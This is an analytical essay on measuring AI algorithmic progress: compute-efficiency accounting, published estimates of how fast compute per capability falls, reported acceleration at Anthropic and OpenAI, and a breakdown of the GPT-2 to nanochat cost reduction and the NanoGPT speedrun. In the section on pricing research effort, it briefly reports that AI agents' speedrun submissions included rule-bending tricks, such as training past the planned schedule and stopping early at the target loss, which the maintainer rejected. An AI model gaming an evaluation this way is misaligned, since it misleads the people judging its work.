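When a new chip and a new training method yield a 1.3× gain only together, each gets 1× if counted first and 1.3× if counted last. A hardware analyst who uses the new chip's peak low-precision speed and a software analyst who compares training methods on that chip can both report 1.3×. Multiplying their figures gives 1.69×, although the combined gain is only 1.3×. A Shapley decomposition would give each change 1.14×, but stating that the gain needs both is more informative.

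### Testing the figure of 4× a year

Byrnes wrote these examples to explain a figure that puzzled him. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the curve linking training cost to capability was shifting by about 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes takes Amodei to mean a gain of at least 3,000×, and can't find enough improvements to account for it. He thinks better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have probably contributed less than 10× since 2018. Gains from utilisation and lower precision are limited, so he suspects that Amodei's figure includes some of them twice.

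The 3,000× figure assumes that the rate held for all seven years. Amodei described 4× as the number "today" and said that progress had probably sped up a lot since 2020, when his team estimated 1.68× a year. He later referred to cost decreases in 2023 and 2024. If the rate was 1.68× until 2020 and then climbed steadily to 4× by 2025, the gain over seven years would be about 330×. Byrnes doubts that progress sped up much, because the easiest improvements should have come first. One reader replied that the number of researchers has also grown.

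The figure may also cover more than algorithms. Amodei defines a "compute multiplier" in dollars, so with a 2× multiplier, $5 million buys what used to cost $10 million. He says new hardware has the same effect, and that the 1.68× estimate left out hardware and efficiency. Later in the essay he calls 4× a year the trend of the "cost curve decrease" and uses it to judge whether the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was unusually cheap.

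On that reading, the 4× already includes better chips. Dividing it by their long-run improvement of 30% to 40% a year leaves about 3× a year for data, methods and utilisation together. This reading fits the essay better than Byrnes's and doesn't require Amodei to have double counted. But the wording is ambiguous, and Amodei lists no multipliers that outsiders could check. A reader who takes the 4× to be purely algorithmic progress and multiplies it by the gain from chips would get more than 5× a year and make the mistake Byrnes describes.

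### What a full grid would cost

A full grid, which tests every combination of old and new components, would settle many of these arguments, but the runs that use old components make it expensive. The eight runs in the example cost $87 million in total, 29 times the cost of the cheapest run. A larger combined gain costs more to measure this way.

Developers can avoid most of this expense. Chips and kernels hardly affect what a model learns if they do the same arithmetic, so short tests are enough to time the four combinations. Developers need full training runs only to compare the old and new data, with one run for each on the fastest system. In the example, those runs cost $6 million and $3 million, for a total of three times the cost of the cheapest run.

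The following estimates apply these ratios to real prices. The 10²² and 10²³ FLOP rows assume H100s at 40% utilisation and a price of $3.44 an hour, which Gundlach quotes for 2024. Byrnes cites a cost of $73 for nanochat, a small modern model that matches GPT-2 on one set of tests. Amodei puts DeepSeek-V3's training cost at about $6 million.

| Cheapest run in the grid | Cost of that run | All eight runs | Two full runs plus short tests |
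|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | $73 | $2,100 | about $220 |
| 10²² FLOP | $24,000 | $0.7 million | about $72,000 |
| 10²³ FLOP | $240,000 | $7 million | about $0.7 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | $6 million | $174 million | about $18 million |

The last column leaves out the short tests, which should need little compute in comparison. Lower precision would require more full runs, because rounding can change what the model learns. Repeating the grid at a tenth and a hundredth of the compute, to see whether the gains depend on scale, would add only 11% to the compute.

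A grid at 10²² FLOP seems the best value. That is close to the 2023 compute budget that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to from far smaller runs, and even the complete grid would cost a frontier developer very little. Anson Ho calls for larger ablations in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At the scale of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei says cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, the complete grid could cost close to a billion dollars.

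### Accounting rules

Without a grid, an analyst can still avoid the worst errors by following a few rules:

1. Fix the capability and the test before comparing costs. Gundlach and colleagues' Transformer is 7.9 times as efficient as their LSTM at one target loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one.
2. Name the chips, their price and the number format. Compare peak speeds at the same precision, and treat a gain from lower precision as a separate item.
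3. State the amount of training compute at which each gain was measured. A gain from a small experiment applies to a large run only if other evidence shows that it holds at that scale.
4. Count each FLOP once, including those spent on other models. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30×. But DistilBERT learned from BERT, and the two together took 103% of BERT's compute. If ten such models shared one teacher, each would account for 13%, a gain of 7.7×.
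5. Put each gain under one heading. If extra chips count as more compute at full utilisation, the work that restored their utilisation can't also count as progress.
6. Report interactions separately. For the example, that means chips 2×, kernels 1.5×, data 2×, and another 1.33× that needs both the chips and the kernels. If readers need a single figure for each cause, add the Shapley values and say how the changes were grouped.

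## How fast the compute needed per capability has fallen

Estimates of how fast training compute per capability falls come mostly from finished models, because few researchers outside the large developers can afford controlled experiments at full scale. Analysts collect each model's release date, training compute and some measure of its ability. Researchers have used such data to estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of anywhere from 2 to 20 each year. These estimates combine the gains from data and methods, but exclude those from chips and kernels.

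### Following the cheapest model at each score

The simplest approach is to list the models whose scores fall within a narrow band, keep each one that used less compute than any before it, and fit a straight line to the base-10 logarithm of compute against release date. If the line drops by 1 each year, the compute needed falls tenfold a year.

Aaron Scher did this in 2025 for many capability bands. In several of them, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year (1.2 to 1.4 orders of magnitude). Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI gives Scher's median as 16×.

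Few models set a record in any one band, so each line depends on a handful of points. In an extreme example from Ho, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used about a fifth of the compute. The gap reflects two companies using different recipes at nearly the same time, but a line through these two points would show compute falling fivefold a month, which compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million times, a year. Taking the median over many bands removes outliers like this, but not a bias that affects every band.

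Comparing models released further apart gives a steadier estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU. Ho's review converts that difference into an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year, based on how MMLU scores rise with pretraining compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. That range is still wide when compounded over five years, from 32× at the low end to 3,125× at the high end.

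### Fitting one formula to all the models

A statistical model uses every data point, at the price of assuming how compute, ability and time are related. In their 2024 study, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023, measured by loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text. Their formula is Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with growth over time built in:

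loss = E + A/(N × e^(n×t))^α + B/(D × e^(d×t))^β

Here t is the publication date in years after a fixed starting point. A model published a year later behaves as if it had e^n times the parameters and e^d times the training tokens. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the same FLOP are worth e^(n+d) times as much after a year, and

halving time of the compute needed = ln 2 / (n + d)

The fitted halving time for the compute needed to reach a given capability is about 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8× fall each year, with an interval of 1.8× to 5.3×. A later calculation with updated data widened the yearly interval to 1.5× to 64×.

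Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also used a Shapley decomposition to divide the improvement in prediction between compute and algorithms. Depending on which models they compared, more compute accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement and algorithms for 5% to 40%. Algorithms had the smaller share, even though they saved a lot of compute, because developers' budgets grew faster than the savings. Halving the compute needed every 8 months reduces it by a factor of about 33,000 over ten years.

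### Converting index scores into compute

Loss on Wikipedia text leaves out most of what developers have added since 2023, so Ho and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with their combined benchmark scale. They assume that

capability = k × ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the capability gained from each increase in ln F, and b reflects the quality of the data and methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

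Estimating k on its own requires models that differ in compute but not in recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, provided enough data. The average k is 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability. Excluding distilled models, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models of their time. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

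| Family used to estimate k | k | Capability from 10× compute | Annual fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A small change in k has a large effect because k is in the denominator of an exponent. Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why the LLaMA 3.1 models gain so little from compute. They trusted that result less but had no strong reason to drop it.

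The estimate also depends on the choice of models. The 6× figure comes from the models with the highest capability at each date. Using the models with the highest b, those that made the best use of their compute, gives 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×.

### The estimates side by side

The intervals in the table come from Ho's review, except for the main 2025 estimate, whose range comes from the paper. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

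| Estimate | Method | Data | Annual fall | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Scaling law with time terms | Loss, 2012 to 2023 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | Mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | k from Llama families | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| The same, alternative fit | Ordinary regression | Combined benchmarks | 20× | 7× to 40× |
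| The same, direct observation | Cheapest model per score | Combined benchmarks | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| Scher, 2025 | Cheapest model per score | Bands of similar capability | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement | All training, including reinforcement learning | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) |

The difference between the central estimates compounds over time. At 3× a year, the compute needed for a given capability halves every 7.6 months, and at 16× it halves every 3 months. After four years, it has fallen by a factor of 81 at the first rate and 65,536 at the second.

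An MIT study of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues implies a rate near the bottom of the table. They fitted benchmark performance to training compute, release date and developer. The date terms capture progress that all developers share, and the developer terms capture lasting company advantages. They credit shared progress with a 7.5-fold fall in the compute needed over about three years, from 2022 to 2025, or roughly 2× a year. Among frontier models, differences in compute explain 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Company advantages matter more for smaller models, where some developers regularly reach a given score with less compute than others. Models from the same company can also differ more than 40-fold in efficiency.

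Ho's review gives another low figure, an annual gain of 2.23×, by extrapolating the scaling curves from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues to 10²³ FLOP, but those experiments leave out everything after pretraining.

Post-training is the main reason Ho's own guess is higher than most of the fitted estimates. The models behind those estimates often had some post-training, but developers publish too little about the compute it takes for anyone to fit a trend. The only evidence is of individual gains, such as early reasoning models needing about a tenth of the compute to match a given score on GPQA and MATH, two tests of science and mathematics. Anthropic has published an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training but gave no reasoning for it.

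Ho has doubts about a rate as high as 10× a year. It would imply a millionfold efficiency gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart and have much in common. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still sees a decent case for a fall of several times a year, partly because estimates from different approaches all suggest such rapid progress is possible.

### Compute and date rise together

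The widest intervals come from a problem that more data of the same kind would not solve. Suppose that frontier capability rises by 0.55 a year, the trend that Ho and colleagues measured, and that frontier training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Since ln 4.5 is about 1.5, compute contributes 1.5 × k a year and data and methods contribute the rest:

annual fall in compute needed = e^((0.55 − 1.5k)/k)

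This gives about 6× with k = 0.168, 2× with k = 0.25, and 55× with k = 0.10. All three values of k fit the frontier trend equally well, because models got larger at a steady pace over time, so we can't use the trend to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its release date.

To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, an analyst needs models trained with old methods and a lot of compute, or with new methods and little compute. Some small recent models fit the second description, but nobody trains a giant model with 2019 methods. Using the Llama families avoids this problem because the recipe is held fixed, but the whole estimate then depends on 12 models from one company. It also assumes that k is the same for every developer and at every scale. If newer methods work better at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, k has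 risen over time and no single annual rate applies to all sizes of run. Ho and colleagues say they did not have enough data to test this.

### Laboratories of unequal skill

Parker Whitfill, the first author of one of the studies in the table, objects to another assumption. The formula that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. In practice some developers have better methods than others, and skill may correlate with budget size.

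An analyst who assumes that two laboratories are equally skilled can overestimate or underestimate k. Suppose the two release models on the same day, one with ten times the compute of the other, and the true k is 0.168. If the laboratory with more compute also has methods worth a 3× gain, its lead is equivalent to 30 times the compute. The analyst attributes the whole lead to the tenfold difference in compute and estimates k at 0.25, so the formula above gives a rate of 2× a year when the true rate is 6×. If the laboratory with less compute has the better methods instead, the analyst estimates k at 0.088, and the formula gives more than 100× a year.

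In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and says it means the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found. If that means dividing the logarithmic growth rate by nine, 3× a year would become 1.13×.

Mertens and colleagues partly answer the objection by estimating each company's average advantage separately. But those averages can't correct for the 40-fold differences they found between models from the same company.

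### What Anthropic's compute figures change

Many of the compute figures in these datasets are guesses, which outsiders often base on a company's power supply. A calculation posted with *My picture of the present in AI* gives about 10²⁷ FLOP as a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. It starts with 300 megawatts of chips, which can do about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second with 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, they would do 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that one training run used all those chips for the full three months, and developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

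In December 2026 Anthropic indicated that such guesses tend to be too high. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Mythos may be an exception. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that people often overestimate the company's training compute and that some of the models below 10²⁶ FLOP advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

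The effect on the estimated rate depends on when the guesses were too high. If r is the estimated compute divided by the actual compute, then for two models T years apart

true annual fall = estimated annual fall × (r of later model / r of earlier model)^(1/T)

Suppose an analyst estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 10× in a year, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP. If the later model actually used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true fall was about 33×. If instead only the earlier estimate was wrong, and that model used 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true fall was 3×. If both estimates are too high by the same factor, the errors cancel.

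The same correction applies to the formula with k, as long as k comes from models with published compute, such as Llama. If outsiders' overestimates had doubled every year, the 6× would become 12×.

Anthropic's statement implies faster progress only if the overestimates have grown. Simon Willison records that in early 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, had to correct an article after Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Because some earlier estimates were also too high, part of the error cancels. But an analyst who extended the old trend of rapidly growing compute into 2026 would have guessed well above 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap has probably widened. The estimates in the table mostly predate the newer models, so the correction matters more for future studies than for the published numbers.

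Random errors have the opposite effect. When an analyst estimates k from all models at once, noise in the compute figures makes compute look less useful than it is, so the fitted k is too low and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

The disclosure also allows a rough check. The leaked chip count and training time for GPT-4 imply about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, so a 2026 Claude model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP used at most four times as much. GPT-4 scores 125.8 on the public index, and Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at 154. A Claude model that advanced the frontier beyond that would score at least 28 points above GPT-4. At k = 0.168, a gain of that size would require about 1,100 times the compute with old methods. Data and methods, including reinforcement learning, must then have supplied a factor of at least 275 in three to four years, or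 4× to 6.5× a year. This result is subject to the uncertainty in k, but it doesn't depend on a guess at the compute of any 2026 model.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, while Mertens and colleagues at MIT credit compute with most of the differences in performance at the frontier. They disagree partly because Mertens and colleagues compare models with very different budgets, while Kaplan describes change over time. But if outsiders overestimate compute most for the strongest models, a regression using those estimates will also attribute to compute some of the performance that better methods produced.

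### Catching up and leading

Studies that track the least compute needed to reach a fixed score measure how quickly other developers can reproduce an existing ability. The first developer to achieve it has to find out what works, usually with a large training run, while later developers know it can be done and often know roughly how.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. Ways of following include distillation, theft, reading about promising techniques, adopting efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven, and buying the same specialised datasets and training environments more cheaply.

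Later models also have advantages that are not really savings in compute. Their developers know which benchmarks matter and can optimise for them, and more test questions have leaked into the training text. A rate of 16× or 20× a year at fixed scores therefore probably overstates how fast a leading developer's own methods will improve. The 6× a year that Ho and colleagues found by following the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, is closer to a leading developer's experience.

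### The acceleration of 2026

All these estimates average over several years, and progress has sped up since. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published record that loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

Standard scaling laws would suggest that loss falls by less each year when effective compute grows steadily. For loss to fall seven times as fast from a lower starting point, the logarithm of effective compute must have grown more than seven times as fast, assuming the loss floor and scaling exponent stayed the same.

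The slow period before 2026 accounts for some of that ratio. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi attributes OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost entirely to post-training and reasoning, which barely show up in loss. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. The test set is also small, and Toby Ord's suspicion that the result is an artefact has not been resolved. But 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's separately measured curve also shows a sharp drop in loss for an internal model from November 2026, which makes a quirk of OpenAI's test a less likely explanation.

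OpenAI attributes its acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. Because OpenAI doesn't separate the effects of research and compute, outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from needing less compute and how much from spending more.

METR had much better access at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

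Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Progress was already fast in the comparison period, since Epoch AI dates an earlier 90% acceleration in the best index score to April 2024.

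A score that rises 1.9 times as fast implies a much larger change in the annual fall in compute needed for a given capability, because capability grows with the logarithm of compute. In the 2025 formula, frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, of which about 0.25 came from more compute and 0.30 from data and methods. If the total rises faster while compute keeps growing at its old pace, the whole increase must come from data and methods. A 1.1-fold speedup would then raise the annual fall from 6× to about 8×, a 1.4-fold speedup to about 22×, and a 1.9-fold speedup to more than 100×. The last figure is hard to believe as an estimate of efficiency, and it suggests that the formula may not hold for recent systems, because it applies a k estimated from older Llama models to systems that owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning.

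The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup, which would leave Anthropic at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. Employees who used the strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If they are right, research output per person has grown far faster than the models have improved, but self-reports are weak evidence.

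Outsiders can't check most of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

Better chips and kernels make a given training run cheaper, but they improve the resulting model only by letting the developer spend more FLOP on it. So if Anthropic's training compute didn't grow faster than before, they can't have caused the acceleration directly. They may have helped indirectly, by making experiments cheaper or by running the AI systems that assist with research. Cleaner data, new training environments and better training methods could each have contributed directly, but neither company has published figures that would separate their effects.

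## From GPT-2 to nanochat: one cost reduction taken apart

GPT-2 is the best-documented case of a falling training cost, because outsiders have matched it several times and published their code, logs and bills. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest version, with about 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 devices for a week. At the rental price of the time, $8 an hour per device, that comes to about $43,000. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy beat GPT-2's Core score with nanochat, his open program for training small chatbots. The run took 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s and cost about $73. Karpathy describes this as a 600-fold cost reduction over seven years, or about 2.5× a year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

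According to RepoPilot, the record has since fallen further, to 1.65 hours on 14 March 2026. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives that model's Core score as 0.2626, against 0.2565 for GPT-2. At the same $24 an hour, the run cost about $40, roughly 1/1,100 of what GPT-2 cost.

These prices cover only the training steps of the final run, not the testing or the experiments that led to the recipe. They also depend on the rental contract. According to the documentation site Mintlify, three hours on spot servers, which the provider can take back at any time, can cost about $20 instead of $72, a 3.6-fold reduction without any technical change.

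### A tentative split

Steven Byrnes suggests a rough division of the 600× in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*:

| Factor | Gain | Share in logarithms | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 6× | 28% | 30% more FLOP per dollar each year |
| Better learning methods | 5× | 25% | Judgement |
| Optimisation for the hardware | 2.5× | 14% | Judgement |
| Better data | 8× | 33% | Judgement |

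Byrnes calculated only the chip factor, as 1.3⁷, or about 6. The 5× is within his ceiling of 10× for learning methods. He gives data the largest factor because GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, and the Core tests measure knowledge and reasoning. He chose numbers that multiply to 600 to see whether his view of progress could account for a 600-fold reduction, so the match is not evidence for any one of them.

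### The replication of 2024

Karpathy had already matched GPT-2 in 2024, for $672. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* attributes the low cost mainly to the cheaper server, since eight H100s cost $28 an hour and OpenAI's 32 TPU devices had cost $256. The hourly price fell about 9×, but peak FLOP per dollar rose only about 5.4×, because the TPU devices, at about 420 TFLOP/s each, had a higher combined peak than the H100s.

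With the factors that Gundlach uses, 10× for chips and 3× for fewer FLOP, the remainder for utilisation is

50,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) = 2.5× if GPT-2 cost $50,000

43,000 / (10 × 3 × 672) = 2.1× if it cost $43,000

His stated 2.25× matches the higher price and the 11× chip factor in his appendix. Correcting the chip factor to 5.5×, to compare the chips at equal precision, leaves a remainder of 3.9× at the lower price.

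The FLOP factor is less certain, because OpenAI never published how many passes GPT-2 made over its training text. Epoch AI's database, which Gundlach quotes, cites one paper that gives 12 passes, based on communication with GPT-2's developers, and another that gives 20 or 100. Gundlach uses 10. Epoch estimates that the text had about 10.7 billion tokens, so each pass took about 9.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. GPT-2's utilisation is the total FLOP divided by what the TPUs could have done in a week at peak speed. The table uses the $43,000 price.

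| Passes | GPT-2's FLOP | GPT-2's utilisation | Remainder if chips gave 10× | Remainder if chips gave 5.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 × 10²⁰ | 12% | 2.1× | 3.9× |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 14% | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| 20 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 24% | 1.1× | 1.9× |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10²¹ | 118% | 0.2× | 0.4× |

That hardware could not have completed a hundred passes in a week. Twenty passes, which Gundlach rejects, is harder to rule out, because with the corrected chip factor the remainder is a plausible 1.9×.

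### What nanochat's log adds

The log of the $73 run gives a firmer split than either of these. nanochat's *Leaderboard* records 4.33 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 10,949 seconds, or 494 TFLOP/s per H100, half the chip's 16-bit peak. At $3 per chip-hour, peak FLOP per dollar had risen 6.3× since GPT-2. The only large unknown is again the number of passes.

| Factor | GPT-2 made 10 passes | GPT-2 made 20 passes | Byrnes's numbers |
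|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP per dollar | 6.3× | 6.3× | 6× |
| Utilisation | 4.2× | 2.1× | 2.5× |
| Fewer FLOP, from data and methods | 22× | 44× | 5 × 8 = 40× |
| Total | 589× | 589× | 600× |

Byrnes's guesses hold up well, especially if GPT-2 was trained for close to 20 passes over its data. On a log scale, data and methods account for 50% to 60% of the reduction, and chips for 29%.

Most of the FLOP saving comes from using less text. The run took 16,704 steps of 524,288 tokens each, or 8.8 billion tokens. That is less than one pass over GPT-2's training text, and at most a twelfth of the tokens GPT-2 processed. The model is also smaller, so each token took 1.8 times fewer FLOP.

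The 2024 replication helps separate the effect of data from that of methods. It used the same type of chip and the same dataset as the $73 run, but took 7.9 times as long and used about seven times as many FLOP, by Gundlach's estimate. Better methods, including a better choice of model size, must explain most of that gap. The rest of the FLOP saving, 3× with 10 passes or 6× with 20, came with the move to FineWeb-Edu. This puts the saving from methods somewhat above Byrnes's 5× and the saving from data somewhat below his 8×. The comparison is loose because the 2024 model matched GPT-2 on the common-sense test HellaSwag, not on Core.

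Cleaner text explains only part of the data factor. OpenAI repeated a small dataset many times, and could have saved compute by collecting more text of the same kind and using it once. Gundlach suspects that better quality at a fixed dataset size contributed 2× to 4×.

### From $73 to $40 in six weeks

The later nanochat records show what each change was worth on unchanged chips:

| Date (2026) | Hours | Cost | Main change |
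|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | 3.04 | $73 | First entry |
| 2 February | 2.91 | $70 | 8-bit arithmetic, larger model |
| 5 February | 2.76 | $66 | Twice as many tokens per step |
| 3 March | 2.02 | $48 | New dataset, smaller model |
| 9 March | 1.80 | $43 | Changes found by an AI research system |
| 14 March | 1.65 | $40 | More automated research |

The switch to 8-bit arithmetic saved only 4%, although it doubles the H100's peak speed. Each step ran faster but improved the model slightly less.

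The switch to a new dataset, NVIDIA's ClimbMix, saved 27% and accounts for about half of the six-week gain, measured in logarithms, though Karpathy changed the model's size at the same time. He had already tried several other datasets, including DCLM, and each made the results worse. However, DCLM-Baseline clearly beat FineWeb-Edu on the same Core score in Li and colleagues' much larger runs, so a dataset's gain in one setup is evidently a poor guide to its gain in another.

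Whether a run beats GPT-2 also depends partly on chance. Karpathy ran the 3 March recipe seven times, and the Core scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Only four runs beat GPT-2. The average score was also higher than GPT-2's, but by much less than the variation between runs.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Entrants in the NanoGPT speedrun train a model with at most about 124 million active parameters on eight H100s until its loss on held-out text falls to 3.28. They may change the model's design, the training algorithm and the kernels, but everyone must use the FineWeb dataset, so differences between datasets don't affect the comparison. The speedrun started from llm.c, an earlier program by Karpathy. Willison (2024) noted that llm.c could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20 on eight A100s. The equivalent run took 45 minutes on H100s.

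By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and brought the time down to 1.43 minutes (86 seconds). In May, after dozens of failed experiments, three students cut the record by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2, by adding an adjustable gate to some attention layers, which let the model train in 30 fewer steps (djdumpling, 2026, *modded nanoGPT WR*). Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports that an automated system later cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds, about 35 times faster than the baseline.

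METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by the origin of their ideas. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and ideas invented in the speedrun 1.6 times. Most of the first 20 records brought an old design up to date. So it makes sense that Gundlach spreads the roughly 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives 1.6× a year. Using the two years of the contest instead would give more than 5× a year.

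The most influential invention is Muon, a training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate the rest. Developers have since used it in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Other records needed hardly any research. Contestants gained 9% by upgrading PyTorch, and 30% by adopting FlexAttention, a newly released PyTorch tool for writing efficient attention patterns.

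### Where the kernel gains went

Gundlach's figure of about 1.1× for everything except fewer FLOP leaves out FlashAttention and fused kernels, because the contest's starting program already had them.

Parker Whitfill, whom METR cites, estimates a total speedup of 707× on fixed hardware since the original GPT-2 training, including the gains from 16-bit arithmetic and FlashAttention. Whitfill and Gundlach both find that FLOP efficiency improved by about 1.6× to 1.7× a year, which compounds to 27× to 41× over seven years. Dividing 707× by that range leaves roughly 17× to 26× for faster execution. Much of this probably depends on the chip as well as the software, since old 32-bit code would leave most of an H100's speed unused.

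The 1.1× is also a net figure, since it measures the rise in FLOP per second from the first program to the last. The PyTorch upgrade alone would account for nearly all of it. Yet *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* credits engineering with about 9 of the 28 seconds saved by a series of changes in 2025, and other records also used faster kernels. Either the FLOP estimates, which Gundlach obtained from AI models, are somewhat wrong, or some of the changes that saved FLOP also made the chips less busy and kernel improvements made up for it.

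### Pricing research effort

Because speedrun records come regularly and are cheap to check, METR has used them to estimate what a 1% speedup costs. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speedup, had taken about 140 hours, or 14 hours per 1%. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised the result because the model's estimates were lower than what the contributors reported. This gave 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500. The cost per 1% stayed about the same as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

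METR compares AI agents with people by their expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent achieves the same speedup as people would. Agents are better value only below that budget. METR had six models try to improve on an 85.56-second record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run, including the chips for experiments. Claude Opus 4.8's horizon was $3,300 and GPT-5.5's was $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found no speedups that retesting confirmed.

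The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people needed $1,000 per 1%, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup. He rejected tricks such as training past the planned end of the schedule and stopping as soon as the loss reached the target.

Newer systems do better. Recursive's 2.2-second saving is a 2.8% gain, which would cost about $7,000 in human labour at METR's rate. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a related contest on training algorithms. GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record, Opus 4.8 closed 39%, and Claude Fable 5 closed 82% after almost nine days of work.

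### What carries over to frontier runs

The gain from cheaper chips applies to a run of any size, but the gains from data and methods may not. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about two million times as much compute as the $73 run. The two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' accounting, from the Transformer and from rebalancing parameters and text, grow with scale. They barely appear in this comparison because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and rebalancing gives a gain of less than 2× at its compute budget.

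Small runs can also exaggerate progress. Gundlach finds slightly larger speedrun gains in smaller models, and reports that the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, expects some of the tricks not to scale. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would help in real training, though Muon shows that some do. Karpathy accepts only changes that work at several model sizes, to avoid tuning too narrowly, and the improvements that AI found on a 12-layer nanochat model also worked on a 24-layer one. Frontier developers still have to test such ideas over a far wider range of sizes.

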